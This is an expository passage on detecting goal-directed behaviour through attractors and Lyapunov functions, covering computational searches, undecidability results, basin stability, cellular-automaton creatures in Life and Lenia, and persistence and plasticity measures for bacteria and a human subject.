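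Impossible goals are harder for the test, because no experiment can supply the missing object. Lee and McShea report that Douglas Ehring raised them against Nagel, who required a goal-directed system to be capable of adjusting itself so as to reach its goal. Ehring returned to the subject in *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986). Consider a controller with instructions to hold one room at both 18 and 22 degrees. If it minimizes the sum of the squared errors, its cost at temperature T is

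(T − 18)² + (T − 22)² = 2(T − 20)² + 8

The controller settles at 20 degrees, which is neither of its targets. The constant 8 measures how far it falls short of meeting both, but constants don't affect the motion, so a controller whose only target was 20 degrees could behave identically.

### Deadlines and open-ended goals

*The ground of optimization* suggests testing whether a system tends toward its target up to some time T. This helps with the cleaning robot that has no charger. If T comes before the battery is flat, the robot can reach a clean floor in that time but not its flat-battery state.

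A deadline can also make a system appear to have a goal it lacks. Someone who watches the rock-paper-scissors population from time 0 to 3.8 sees paper's share rise steadily from 0.25 to 0.5, and could conclude that the population is heading for paper. Between 3.8 and 7.5 it seems to be heading for scissors. The test can avoid this mistake by fixing T first and requiring trajectories from many starting states to reach the same target by then. But the players fail the test again under that requirement, and a deadline doesn't help the test detect the goal of someone looking for the Grail.

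Flint also counts a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimizing system. Its target is a high bank balance, but Flint notes that the balance has no upper bound, so there is "no fixed point but rather a continuous gradient". An observer could choose a threshold, such as a million dollars, and see the shortfall reach zero. The same is true of two million, or any other amount the person goes on to exceed, but none of these thresholds is the goal. The review beneath Flint's essay suggests that utility functions, which grade states continuously, suit agents better than target sets. A utility function can rank every balance above all smaller ones without having a best state.

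The test could therefore accept steady progress without an attractor. But a log drifting down a river and a car's odometer also make steady progress, and recovery from a single push doesn't distinguish them from someone making money. If a thief takes 1,000 dollars from someone who saves 100 dollars a day, the balance starts rising again but stays 1,000 dollars lower than it would have been. Similarly, a log dragged ten meters upstream starts drifting down again but stays ten meters behind where it would have been.

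Blocking the usual route is more informative. A dam stops the log, but a shopkeeper who loses the shop may raise the balance again by finding a job, borrowing money or opening another shop. This is good evidence of a goal, but it comes mostly from the variety of obstacles the person can overcome and very little from the decreasing function.

Even then, the observer doesn't know whether the goal is open-ended. Someone saving $300,000 for a house and someone who wants as much money as possible may behave alike for years. Giving each $300,000 would probably distinguish them, since the first would buy the house and the second would keep saving.

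## Finding Lyapunov functions and basins from equations and data

By the converse theorems, a stable system has a Lyapunov function, but their proofs construct it from complete trajectories, which an observer rarely has. If the system has few enough states, as a trained policy on a small grid does, a computer can follow the trajectory from every starting state to its end. Otherwise the observer has to search for a function, using either the equations of motion or recordings alone.

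### Sums of squares

If the velocity is a polynomial in the state, a polynomial is a natural choice for V. It is hard to check that V is positive and dV/dt negative at every state. Even deciding whether a polynomial of degree four ever goes below zero is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many puzzles and scheduling problems that have no known fast method.

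Engineers get around this by asking for more than they need. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe the standard approach, which requires both V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, and for a fixed degree a computer can search for one efficiently by semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. For example, take

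dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = −x − y³

and try V = ax² + by². Then

−dV/dt = 2ax² − 2(a − b)xy + 2by⁴

If a and b differ, the middle term makes this negative at some states near the origin. With a = b = 1, it equals 2x² + 2y⁴, a sum of squares, so x² + y² is a Lyapunov function.

The search can fail even if a polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares Lyapunov function of that degree. Raising the degree may help, but the matrices grow quickly. If every term in the velocity has degree three and V has degree four, the largest matrix has 220 rows for 10 variables and 171,700 for 100.

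### Stable systems that polynomials can't certify

In 2011 Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Parrilo published a stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree:

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y

Here y decays to zero whatever x does, and x then decays too. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin, because

dV/dt = −[x² + x²(1 − y)² + x²y² + 2y²] / (1 + x²)

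is negative everywhere else.

No polynomial works as a Lyapunov function here because x can become enormous before it decays. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) gives the exact solution, in which a system starting at (k, k) reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), x climbs to about 8,100 in 2.3 units of time. Meanwhile, V falls from 104.6 to 19.0, while x² + y² rises from 200 to 66 million. As k increases, a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows no faster than some power of k, but its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially, so every polynomial candidate rises along some trajectory. The paper also shows that no ratio of polynomials works.

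An observer who cared only about small deviations wouldn't notice the problem, since x² + y² falls everywhere within distance 1 of the origin. But some systems defeat polynomials even there. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, describe one that GPT-5.6-Sol Pro discovered. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, it is

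dr/dt = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1)

dθ/dt = r²

The state's distance from the origin grows 34-fold twice during each turn around it, but the state ends the turn about 535 times closer than it began. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases throughout, but no polynomial in the original coordinates does, no matter how close to the origin the system starts. The example disproved a conjecture by Ahmadi about homogeneous systems, in which every term of the velocity has the same degree.

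### No general algorithm

A better choice of functions can't remove the difficulty altogether, because deciding stability is hard. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a differential equation. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that exactly one condition in each group of three is true. They write a polynomial V of degree four that is positive away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The system that moves down the slope of V is asymptotically stable under the same condition, so a fast test for stability would also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

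They prove that it is just as hard to decide whether a given ball lies inside a basin of attraction. This result bears directly on a test that requires a broad basin.

In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems. Korda (2026) used ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to prove that none can, in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. The proof converts a simple computer with a given input into a polynomial system whose equilibrium is stable if and only if the computer eventually halts. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can predict halting in general.

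Korda's main theorem concerns only whether trajectories stay near the equilibrium. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended the undecidability result to convergence from every starting state. Their result holds for homogeneous systems of every odd degree from three up, given enough variables.

Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that if one of these homogeneous systems is asymptotically stable, it has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials. A procedure due to Alfred Tarski can determine, one degree at a time, whether such a function exists. This search eventually succeeds if the system is stable and runs forever if it isn't. There is no computable rule for when to give up, since such a rule would decide stability. An observer therefore can't conclude from a long, unsuccessful search alone that there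 is no Lyapunov function.

These theorems are about methods that must work for every system. Many individual systems are easy, including any whose small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially, as a damped pendulum's do. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that a computer can check this quickly from the linear part of the equations.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

An observer can use machine learning to guess a Lyapunov function and check it afterward. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao did this with a neural network and two programs that take turns. The first program adjusts the network until it meets Lyapunov's conditions at a set of sample states. The second, a verifier, searches the region for states that violate those conditions. The method adds any violations to the training samples and repeats until the verifier can prove that there are none.

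A verifier can cover every state in a region, unlike a spot check. It may divide the region into boxes and compute bounds on V and dV/dt that hold throughout each box. The number of boxes can grow rapidly with the number of variables. Fu, Li and You (2026) note in *SLyM* that verifiers often run out of time on networks for systems with only four to six variables.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to produce a formula instead. They needed many stable systems with known Lyapunov functions, so they generated a random V first and then built a system for it. They set the velocity to point down V's slope, rescaled its components, and added motion along the surfaces where V is constant. This added motion, like the circling at rate w in the earlier example, leaves dV/dt unchanged, but it makes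 V harder to recover from the equations.

On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, their best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for their sum-of-squares program. Nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable, so the 10.1 percent is hard to judge. On polynomial systems that an existing solver could handle, a model solved 84 percent, while 25 master's students in mathematics solved about 9 percent of the problems they received.

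One of the models also generated ln(1 + 5x²) + y² for the system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. This function works as well as ln(1 + x²) + y² but ranks the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the opposite order, so better search helps detect goal-directed behavior but doesn't help identify the goal.

Alfarano and colleagues require only that V never rises, so an accepted function may not show convergence. For the system dx/dt = 2y², dy/dt = −10y, their model found

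V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y²

which changes at the rate −y²(116y² + 120). But every state with y = 0 is at rest, so a system pushed along the x axis simply stays where the push left it. The origin is stable but isn't an attractor.

Fu and colleagues built SLyM, which uses a small language model to propose which terms V should contain, such as x² or x·eˣ, and an optimization program to calculate their coefficients. They compared it with earlier methods on 600 randomly generated systems and 109 from the control literature, allowing each method 300 seconds per system.

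| Method | Generated systems solved (of 600) | Literature systems solved (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network method | 77 | 63 |
| 2024 transformer | 141 | 41 |
| Sums of squares | 174 | 68 |
| SLyM | 326 | 92 |

The sum-of-squares program can't handle the 200 generated systems that aren't polynomial. Of the other 400, SLyM solved 218 and the sum-of-squares program solved 174. The totals also include functions that passed numerical checks without a complete formal proof.

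### A function that fits any recording

An observer without equations has only a finite list of recorded states, and some function decreases along almost any such list. The observer can number the states in each recording in order and give state k the value 1/k. If no state occurs twice, these values can't conflict, and a smooth function can take all of them. This function can also be zero at any one unrecorded state and positive everywhere else, so the observer can choose the "goal" in advance and fit the function to it.

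This can be misleading. In suitable units, the state of a frictionless pendulum making small swings goes round a circle every 6.28 units of time, so the pendulum has no Lyapunov function. But a recording of the first 6 units contains no repetition, so a flexible function can fall all along it. A flexible function could almost certainly also fall along a thousand recorded positions of a dust grain jittering in water, because the grain practically never returns to exactly the same position.

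A recording can rule out every candidate Lyapunov function V only if it contains a loop. A near-repetition is also informative if the observer limits how steep V can be. For example, if V must fall by 1 between two states 0.01 apart, its slope must be at least 100 somewhere between them.

Another safeguard is to require a short formula, which can't match an arbitrary list of values. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) does this, using states sampled along trajectories to search for a formula. Even a short formula can fit a few trajectories by luck, so the observer has to hold the function fixed, start the system from states not used in the fitting, disturb it partway along its path, and check whether the function still decreases.

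### What a thousand successes show

Suppose the observer draws 1,000 states at random and V is falling at all of them. If V failed to fall at a share p of the states, the chance of missing every violation would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.003, so the observer can say with 95 percent confidence that violations make up at most about 0.3 percent of the states. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would require sampling about 30,000 states.

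The calculation assumes independent draws and a function chosen beforehand. A thousand successive states from one trajectory aren't independent, because neighboring states are similar. The limit also applies only to the region and sampling rule the observer used.

In many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still contain a small share of the volume. A box half as wide as the sampled region in each of ten directions contains 1/1024 of its volume, or about 0.1 percent. If V rose throughout that box, a sample of 1,000 random states would have a 38 percent chance of missing it entirely.

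Rare violations can also keep most trajectories from reaching the target. Suppose the state space is a disk of radius 1 with the target at its center. The ring between 0.05 and 0.074 from the center covers about 0.3 percent of the disk. If the system moves outward in that ring and inward everywhere else, every trajectory that starts beyond the ring, in more than 99 percent of the disk, gets stuck at the ring's outer edge. So the observer also needs to check where trajectories end.

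### Basin stability

According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), direct methods of constructing a Lyapunov function are typically inefficient for systems with many variables and give conservative estimates of the basin. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring the share of starting states that reach the attractor, which they call basin stability. They estimate it without a Lyapunov function, by running the system from random starting states and counting how many reach the attractor.

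If 400 of 500 starts reach the attractor, the estimate is 0.80. Its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018

so the true share probably lies between about 0.76 and 0.84. The formula doesn't contain the number of variables, so 500 starts are as informative about a system with 300 variables as about one with two.

Menck and colleagues illustrate the measure with a simple model of the Amazon. Forest cover C, a share between 0 and 1, grows if it is above a critical threshold and dies back to savanna otherwise:

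dC/dt = g(1 − C)C − mC above the threshold

dC/dt = −mC below it

With g = 1 and m = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, basin stability, measured over starting values of C spread evenly between 0 and 1, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The forest still recovers from small losses at the same rate, so an observer who tested only small disturbances would see no change.

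Basin stability depends on how the starting points are chosen. In the two-well system dx/dt = x − x³, the basin of attraction of x = 1 is always the positive numbers, but its basin stability can take almost any value.

| Range of starting states | Basin stability of 1 |
|---|---|
| −4 to 1 | 0.20 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 to 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00 |

Menck and colleagues therefore define basin stability relative to a region. Changing the region made no qualitative difference in their networks of oscillators, but the two-well system shows that this isn't guaranteed. They suggest combining the measure with a realistic distribution of disturbances. For a test of goals, that means choosing the starting states and pushes before seeing the results. Even then, a high score isn't enough to show a goal, because a damped pendulum scores 1 over any range of angles and speeds.

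### Basins with tentacles

Instead of sampling the whole state space, an observer might push the system away from its attractor in many directions, note how far it can go before it fails to return, and estimate the basin's volume from those distances. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, show how badly this can go wrong. They simulated a ring of 83 oscillators, each with a phase θᵢ that its two neighbors pull toward their own:

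dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The ring has 41 stable states. In one of them all the oscillators are in phase, and in the others the phases make 1 to 20 full twists around the ring in either direction. The basins are hard to find, but finding a Lyapunov-type function is easy because the ring always moves down the slope of minus the sum of cos(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ).

Zhang and Strogatz pushed the ring away from each stable state in 1,000 random directions and recorded where it first left the basin. The distances were fairly similar in all directions, as they would be for compact basins. Yet cubes of the corresponding size, one for each stable state, would together fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. A cube can span much of each phase's range and still have a tiny volume. With 83 phases, a cube that spans 39 percent of each range fills 0.39⁸³ of the space, or about 10⁻³⁴.

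Random starts from the whole space showed that nearly all of the rest of each basin lay farther from the attractor than the points where the local pushes had first taken the ring out of it. A straight line from the attractor often left the basin and reentered it farther away. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and almost all its volume in long, tangled tentacles.

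Zhang and Strogatz explain this by counting basins. If each basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in every direction, filling the space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵. The ring has only 41, so they can't all be compact. The same reasoning applies to any bounded system with far fewer than 2ⁿ attractors, where n is the number of variables. The basins in such a system don't have to have tentacles, since a single attractor's basin can fill the space, but Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacles to be common.

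Random starts can also miss attractors. In ten million runs, none ended in a state with more than 8 twists, so sampling missed 24 of the 41 attractors. An observer who already knows where those attractors are can easily detect them with local pushes.

Groisman (2026) proved in *The tentacles landscape* that basins have this shape in a closely related family of rings, where the coupling between neighbors increases with their phase difference until they are in opposite phase. In these rings, the number of twists in the starting state almost always determines the number in the final state. For 83 oscillators, Groisman's formula implies that about 15 percent of all starting states lead to the in-phase state. The largest ball around the in-phase state that lies entirely in its basin has a radius of 2.2, while a typical starting state is about 16.5 from the in-phase state.

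A typical start is also very close to another basin. Among 83 neighboring pairs with random phases, the pair nearest to opposite phase is on average only about 2 degrees from it. Turning one oscillator just past that point changes the number of twists by one, and so changes where the ring ends up. The in-phase state therefore has a good deal of plasticity, since a fair share of all starts lead to it, but a tiny push at the start can divert the ring permanently. The ring reliably recovers only near the attractor, so a test that applies pushes only after the system has settled would miss this early sensitivity.

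Computers can map such basins incorrectly even when the equations are known. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on models of tightly packed soft spheres, in which standard optimization programs assigned starting states to the wrong basins and produced fractal-looking boundaries that didn't exist. Steps that were too long caused the same kind of error in Flint's square-root program.

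## Simulated creatures in cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all use the same rule to update their states according to the cells around them. Some automata produce moving patterns that keep their shape. Researchers can disturb such a pattern however they like, repeat the test exactly and track every cell afterward. Although they know the rule completely, they still have to find out by experiment which disturbances a pattern survives.

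### Every possible surrounding of a glider

In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off and has eight neighbors. An off cell turns on if exactly three neighbors are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. A glider is a group of five on cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell along a diagonal. Ignoring rotations and reflections, it alternates between two shapes, a "wedge" and a "rocket".

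In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) counted the off cells next to a glider as part of it, because the glider's next state depends on them. Another 24 cells surround this enlarged glider. Each can be on or off, so there are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both glider shapes and checked whether a glider was still there one step later.

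The wedge survives 72,440 of the surroundings, about 0.43 percent, and the rocket survives 22,496, about 0.13 percent. Beer sorted these survivable surroundings into six classes by the change each one causes. In two classes, the glider behaves as it would on an empty grid. The other four turn or reflect it, and 59 percent of the surroundings that the wedge survives reverse its direction.

The rule determines each class. For one kind of reversal, one particular cell must be on and six others must be off. Another six must form one of four patterns, and the remaining 11 can be on or off, which gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 surroundings.

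A glider that survives one step can still be destroyed later, because the extra cells beside it keep evolving. On an otherwise empty grid, the wedge survives one step in 72,440 surroundings, two steps in 4,458, and more than ten in 2,241. The last figure is about one in 7,500 of all possible surroundings, so the wedge's basin stability under random surroundings is roughly 0.0001.

Like the barrier in Flint's valley, the extra cells are a one-time disturbance if the system is the whole grid. If the system is only the glider, they disturb it for as long as they stay nearby.

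Ezequiel Di Paolo has objected that survival is a yes-or-no standard, which can't make one state better than another. Beer replies that a glider's state affects what it can survive next, which grades its states implicitly. The glider's wedge shape survives over three times as many surroundings as its rocket shape. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes, so this grade rises on one step and falls on the next, and can't serve as a Lyapunov function.

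### Lenia

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, generalized the Game of Life to cells that can take any value from 0 to 1. At each step, every cell computes a weighted average u of the values around it. A growth function turns this average into a rate between −1 and 1. The cell's value then changes by a small fraction of that rate, without going below 0 or above 1. For the Orbium, a disk-shaped pattern that glides across the grid, the growth function is

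G(u) = 2e^(−(u − 0.15)²/(2 × 0.016²)) − 1

A cell grows when the average amount of matter around it is between about 0.131 and 0.169, and shrinks outside that range.

Chan cataloged more than 400 species of self-maintaining patterns, some of them slightly lopsided. When Chan made two of the lopsided ones perfectly symmetric, they stayed symmetric until a small disturbance, such as a 1-degree rotation, and then slowly became lopsided again. An exactly symmetric pattern stays symmetric because the rule treats left and right alike, but the symmetric form is not an attractor. It resembles the unstable equilibrium at 0 in the two-well system.

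### Hiding part of the grid

Cool and colleagues took four moving patterns, which they call creatures, from Chan's catalog and hid parts of the grid from them. For each cell near a hidden region, they left the hidden cells out of the average and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1.

A hidden region can disturb a creature before the two touch. Suppose a cell at the edge of an Orbium has an average of 0.15, so it is growing at the full rate. If a hidden region then covers empty cells that carry 20 percent of the weight in that average, the average rises to 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875, and the growth rate falls from 1 to −0.87.

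For any one cell, leaving out the hidden values has the same effect as replacing them with the average of the visible ones. Beside a creature, this is like putting some matter in the empty space. So although Cool and colleagues describe the hidden regions as providing no information, the experiment doesn't separate a response to missing information from a response to extra matter. Testing the creatures with real patches of matter would help distinguish the two.

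The main experiment used ten layouts of hidden regions. Each creature started at the center of each layout, facing each of 360 directions in turn, for a total of 14,400 runs of 2,000 steps each.

To measure recovery, the researchers needed a way to recognize a creature. Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, list what counts as a self-maintaining pattern, and how to detect one automatically, among the open questions about Lenia. Cool and colleagues used the following method:

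1. Sort the nonzero cell values on the grid from highest to lowest.
2. Compare this list with a typical one, the median of 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed creature. The distance is the average difference between corresponding entries.
3. Count the creature as recovered once its average distance over five consecutive steps is below the largest distance found among the snapshots.
4. Count it as dead if its total mass falls below 0.01. Any other outcome counts as "not recovered", which includes spreading across the grid ("explosion") and turning into a different pattern ("metamorphosis").

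Sorting the values discards their positions, so the distance doesn't change when a creature moves or turns. It also wouldn't change if someone scrambled the creature's cells, though Cool and colleagues report that it reliably separates the outcomes they care about. The distance is not a Lyapunov function, because it fluctuates even in an undisturbed creature.

### Which creatures turned away

Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nothing in the rule was designed to make them do so. Cool and colleagues call this "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. The Orbium, O2u in Chan's code, moves straight ahead until a hidden region affects its cells' averages. If the region is ahead and to the right, the Orbium turns left, more sharply as it gets closer. It turns away best when it approaches at an angle and worst when it approaches head-on.

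The researchers then placed a permanent hidden patch of 3 by 3 cells at each active cell of each creature in turn. A patch on the right generally turned the creature left, and vice versa.

| Creature | Near large hidden regions | Where a small patch is lethal | Turns caused by small patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2u | Turns away | Middle of the front edge, widening into the core | Up to nearly 180 degrees |
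| K4s | Follows the edge, or reverses | A few places behind the turning zones | Gentle or nearly complete reversals |
| K6s | Often follows the edge | Nowhere | Weak |
| S1s | Dies | Most of the front | Weak |

Large turns occurred only when the creature took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way. Many long, distorted recoveries produced hardly any turn, so distortion seems necessary but not sufficient for a large turn. The places where a patch caused large turns were often next to places where it killed the creature.

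Cool and colleagues infer that a creature making a large turn passes close to the edge of its basin. The slow recoveries fit this explanation, since a state in the two-well system also takes longer to reach 1 when it starts closer to the boundary at 0. But the evidence is indirect, because two neighboring places on a creature's body need not correspond to neighboring states of the whole grid. Nobody has located the basin's edge, and tests with small hidden patches sample only one slice of the basin. Such partial sampling can be misleading, as it is for the ring of oscillators, whose basins have long tentacles.

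### Form returns, heading doesn't

A creature's attractor is a family of states, because the same form can occupy any position and face any direction. If the creature survives a disturbance, it regains its form but may face a new direction. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality* because many starting states lead to the same form but not the same heading.

In their explanation, avoidance requires that a creature can change its heading without changing its form, and that disturbances to its form also shift its heading. S1s meets the first requirement but hardly the second. The arrangement of the body also matters. O2u's turning zones lie in front of its lethal core, so an approaching hidden region usually turns the creature before reaching the core. S1s has lethal zones along its front edge, with no turning zones ahead of them.

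This explains how avoidance is possible, but it doesn't predict which creatures will show it. Cool and colleagues don't know why some rules connect disturbances to turns and others don't. They tested only four creatures, none of which pulsates, with one type of disturbance. Their two requirements also don't determine the direction of the turn. A creature that turned toward hidden regions could meet both, though it would probably die sooner.

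### Survival, form or avoidance

Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures' more fundamental goal is to preserve their form, and that they change direction to do so. The behavior of K6s supports this goal over avoidance, because K6s can travel along the edge of a hidden region for a long time, which does its form little harm but would be a poor way to avoid the region.

However, the attractor can't show that avoidance helps preserve the form. On a grid with no hidden regions, every heading belongs to the attractor, so any Lyapunov function for it has the same value whichever way the creature faces. That value can change as the form is distorted and recovers, but it doesn't indicate whether the creature ends up heading away from danger. Being clear of hidden regions isn't an attractor in these experiments either, because the opposite edges of the grid are joined and a creature that turns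 away from one region can run into another.

Metamorphosis would separate the goal of keeping a particular form from the goal of surviving in any form. A disturbed creature that turns into a different stable pattern has failed at the first goal and arguably succeeded at the second. Under an attractor theory, this can't count as a failure, and the creature is instead treated as having a new goal, as with the faulty thermostat.

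The empty grid, in which the creature is dead, also passes the attractor test, as the cleaning robot's flat battery did. With the Orbium's growth function, if every cell is below 0.13, every average is also below 0.13, so every nonzero cell shrinks until the grid is empty. The highest cell value is a Lyapunov function here because it falls at every step until it reaches zero. It is much easier to find a Lyapunov function for the creature's death than for its survival.

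### Measuring goals by the shape of a basin

Cool and colleagues object to Heylighen's energy condition because it could exclude any system that uses energy in an unusual or hidden way, even if its behavior is rich. Their alternative is a measure based on the shape of basins, but it is not yet known whether this can work. The measure might combine the attractor's number of dimensions, the strength of the connection between disturbances and free variables such as heading, and the geometry near the basin's edge.

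Such a measure would have to deal with a ball in a ring-shaped gutter. After a push, the ball returns to the bottom of the gutter but can come to rest anywhere around the ring, so it has partial equifinality. If something bumps it from the right, it rolls to the left and stays there, which looks like a simple kind of avoidance. Cool and colleagues would presumably accept the ball as a weak case, but the measure would then need a basis for scoring O2u higher. O2u responds before contact, but that is a fact about its cells' averages, and it isn't clear that the shape of a basin would reveal it.

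### Searching for robust creatures

Chan found many of Lenia's patterns by hand, and few were selected for surviving collisions. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) automated the search and made robustness part of it. Their program picks a target position on the grid, then uses gradient descent to adjust the rule and the starting pattern until a compact pattern gets close to the target. It gradually moves the targets farther away and into an area of randomly placed obstacles, which destroy any matter that touches them.

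Ten guided searches produced 1,600 combinations of a rule and a starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave stable moving patterns, and 261 of those survived at least 95 percent of a set of obstacle tests. Random search with the same number of simulations found only 30 stable moving patterns, though a larger share of them, 20, met the same standard. The guided searches' patterns were also faster among obstacles and coped better when the obstacles moved.

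Hamon and colleagues treat the survival rate as a substitute for Beer's complete count, because Lenia has too many states and disturbances to count them all. The rate depends on the choice of obstacles, just as basin stability depends on the choice of starting states. The ten best patterns almost always survived among up to 48 obstacles but had trouble with fast-moving obstacles. They also developed normally when a good deal of noise was added to their starting patterns, which Hamon and colleagues take as evidence that the final form is a strong attractor. Many other starting patterns, such as small disks, died out.

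In another test, the researchers erased part of a creature with no obstacles nearby. It regrew the missing part and set off in a new direction. Cool and colleagues also found that form recovered but heading changed, after a different kind of disturbance.

Unlike Chan's catalog, this work records what the search rewarded, which was getting close to a particular position. The finished creature shows no sign of being directed at that position. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so turning the starting pattern by 90 degrees sends the creature somewhere else. An observer who studied only its attractor would conclude that its goal was to keep its form, and could not recover the search's target position.

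## Measurements on bacteria, cells and a human subject

Living systems are noisier than patterns in a cellular automaton, and nobody can restart a living system from exactly the same state. Researchers therefore need statistics from many irregular paths to judge whether an organism is heading for a goal.

### Turning persistence and plasticity into numbers

Lee and McShea devised measures of the two traditional signs of a goal. Their measure of persistence is

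persistence = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an organism makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0, and an organism whose every move brings it closer scores 1. On an open line R is 0.5, so persistence is 2G/N − 1. On a grid R depends on the position. If the goal lies straight ahead along a grid line, only one of the four possible moves leads closer, and R is 0.25.

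Measuring persistence in this way doesn't require pushing the organism. Lee and McShea reason that a deflected organism is in a new place, so it is enough to measure its tendency to approach the goal from any place. For the same reason, recovery from single pushes was redundant in Flint's definition.

Plasticity compares path length with starting distance. Lee and McShea plot the median path length for each starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. An organism that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. If each extra centimeter of starting distance adds five centimeters to the path, the score is 0.2.

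### Bacteria in a channel, a finger on a hot plate

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of E. coli in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. E. coli swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It can't steer toward the chemical, but it swims for longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, which gave about 265,000 moves, and divided the channel into 11 bands.

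In nine of the bands, persistence was between 0.029 and 0.052. A typical value of 0.04 means 52 percent of moves went up the gradient. With about 25,000 moves per band, the standard error is roughly 0.006 if the moves are independent. They aren't fully independent, because successive moves often belong to the same straight swim, but nine bands would be unlikely to agree so well by chance.

The two end bands scored −0.008 and 0.157. Lee and McShea attribute these scores to their removal of tracks shorter than two seconds. Near either end, a bacterium heading outward soon leaves the camera's view, so the filter removes more of the moves toward the goal at one end and more of the moves away from it at the other.

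The second subject was a person who used one finger to search a metal plate for a heat source hidden underneath. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 units, each about 2.5 centimeters. The person started at the center and moved along the grid lines until they found the source. They did this 40 times, with the source in different places.

| Moves counted | Number of moves | Share toward the goal | Share expected by chance | Persistence |
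|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, typical band | 27,560 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| Bacteria, band with least attractant | 5,263 | 0.579 | 0.500 | 0.157 |
| Person, 1 to 2 units from source | 136 | 0.654 | 0.379 | 0.443 |
| Person, 3 to 4 units | 120 | 0.708 | 0.442 | 0.478 |
| Person, 8 to 9 units | 38 | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.088 |
| Person, 13 to 14 units | 10 | 0.400 | 0.517 | −0.241 |

On average, the person first felt the heat 3.9 units from the source. Persistence was at least 0.39 within about that distance, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from there to 12 units. There were too few moves beyond 12 units to draw firm conclusions.

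The person showed some persistence toward the heat even without being able to feel it. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them into unexplored territory, which on average brought the finger closer to the source. So part of the score reflects a sensible search by someone who didn't yet know where the goal was.

The person's plasticity was 0.176, since each extra unit of starting distance added about 5.7 steps. For the bacteria, Lee and McShea drew a goal line across the channel and measured the paths that reached it. Plasticity was 0.714 for a line at position 300 and 0.502 for a line at position 100, which is closer to the end with the most attractant.

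### Functions that decrease on average

Distance from the goal can't be a Lyapunov function for an organism that moves away from its goal 48 percent of the time. In the simplest model of such an organism, no other function of position works either. Suppose a walker on a line steps toward the goal with probability 0.52 and away from it with probability 0.48. The walker can step from position 10 to position 11 and back, so a function that fell at every step would have to be both lower and higher at 11 than at 10.

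The distance falls by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 steps per move on average, so covering 100 steps takes an average of 100/0.04 = 2,500 moves, with a standard deviation of about 1,250.

Mathematicians call this kind of requirement a Foster–Lyapunov condition, partly after F. G. Foster, who studied queues in the 1950s. The condition is that some function V is never negative and, from every state outside a target set, falls by at least ε per move on average. The average time to reach the set from a state x is then at most V(x)/ε, because V starts at V(x), falls by at least ε per move on average until the set is reached, and can't go below zero. An unbiased walker doesn't meet the condition when V is its distance from the goal. On an unbounded line it is still certain to reach the goal eventually, but the average time is infinite.

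The condition has to exempt the target set because noise keeps driving the system out of it. If the biased walker, on reaching the goal, stays there with probability 0.52 at each move and otherwise steps away, its long-run average distance from the goal is 12 steps. An observer can expect such a system to keep returning to the goal but not to stay there.

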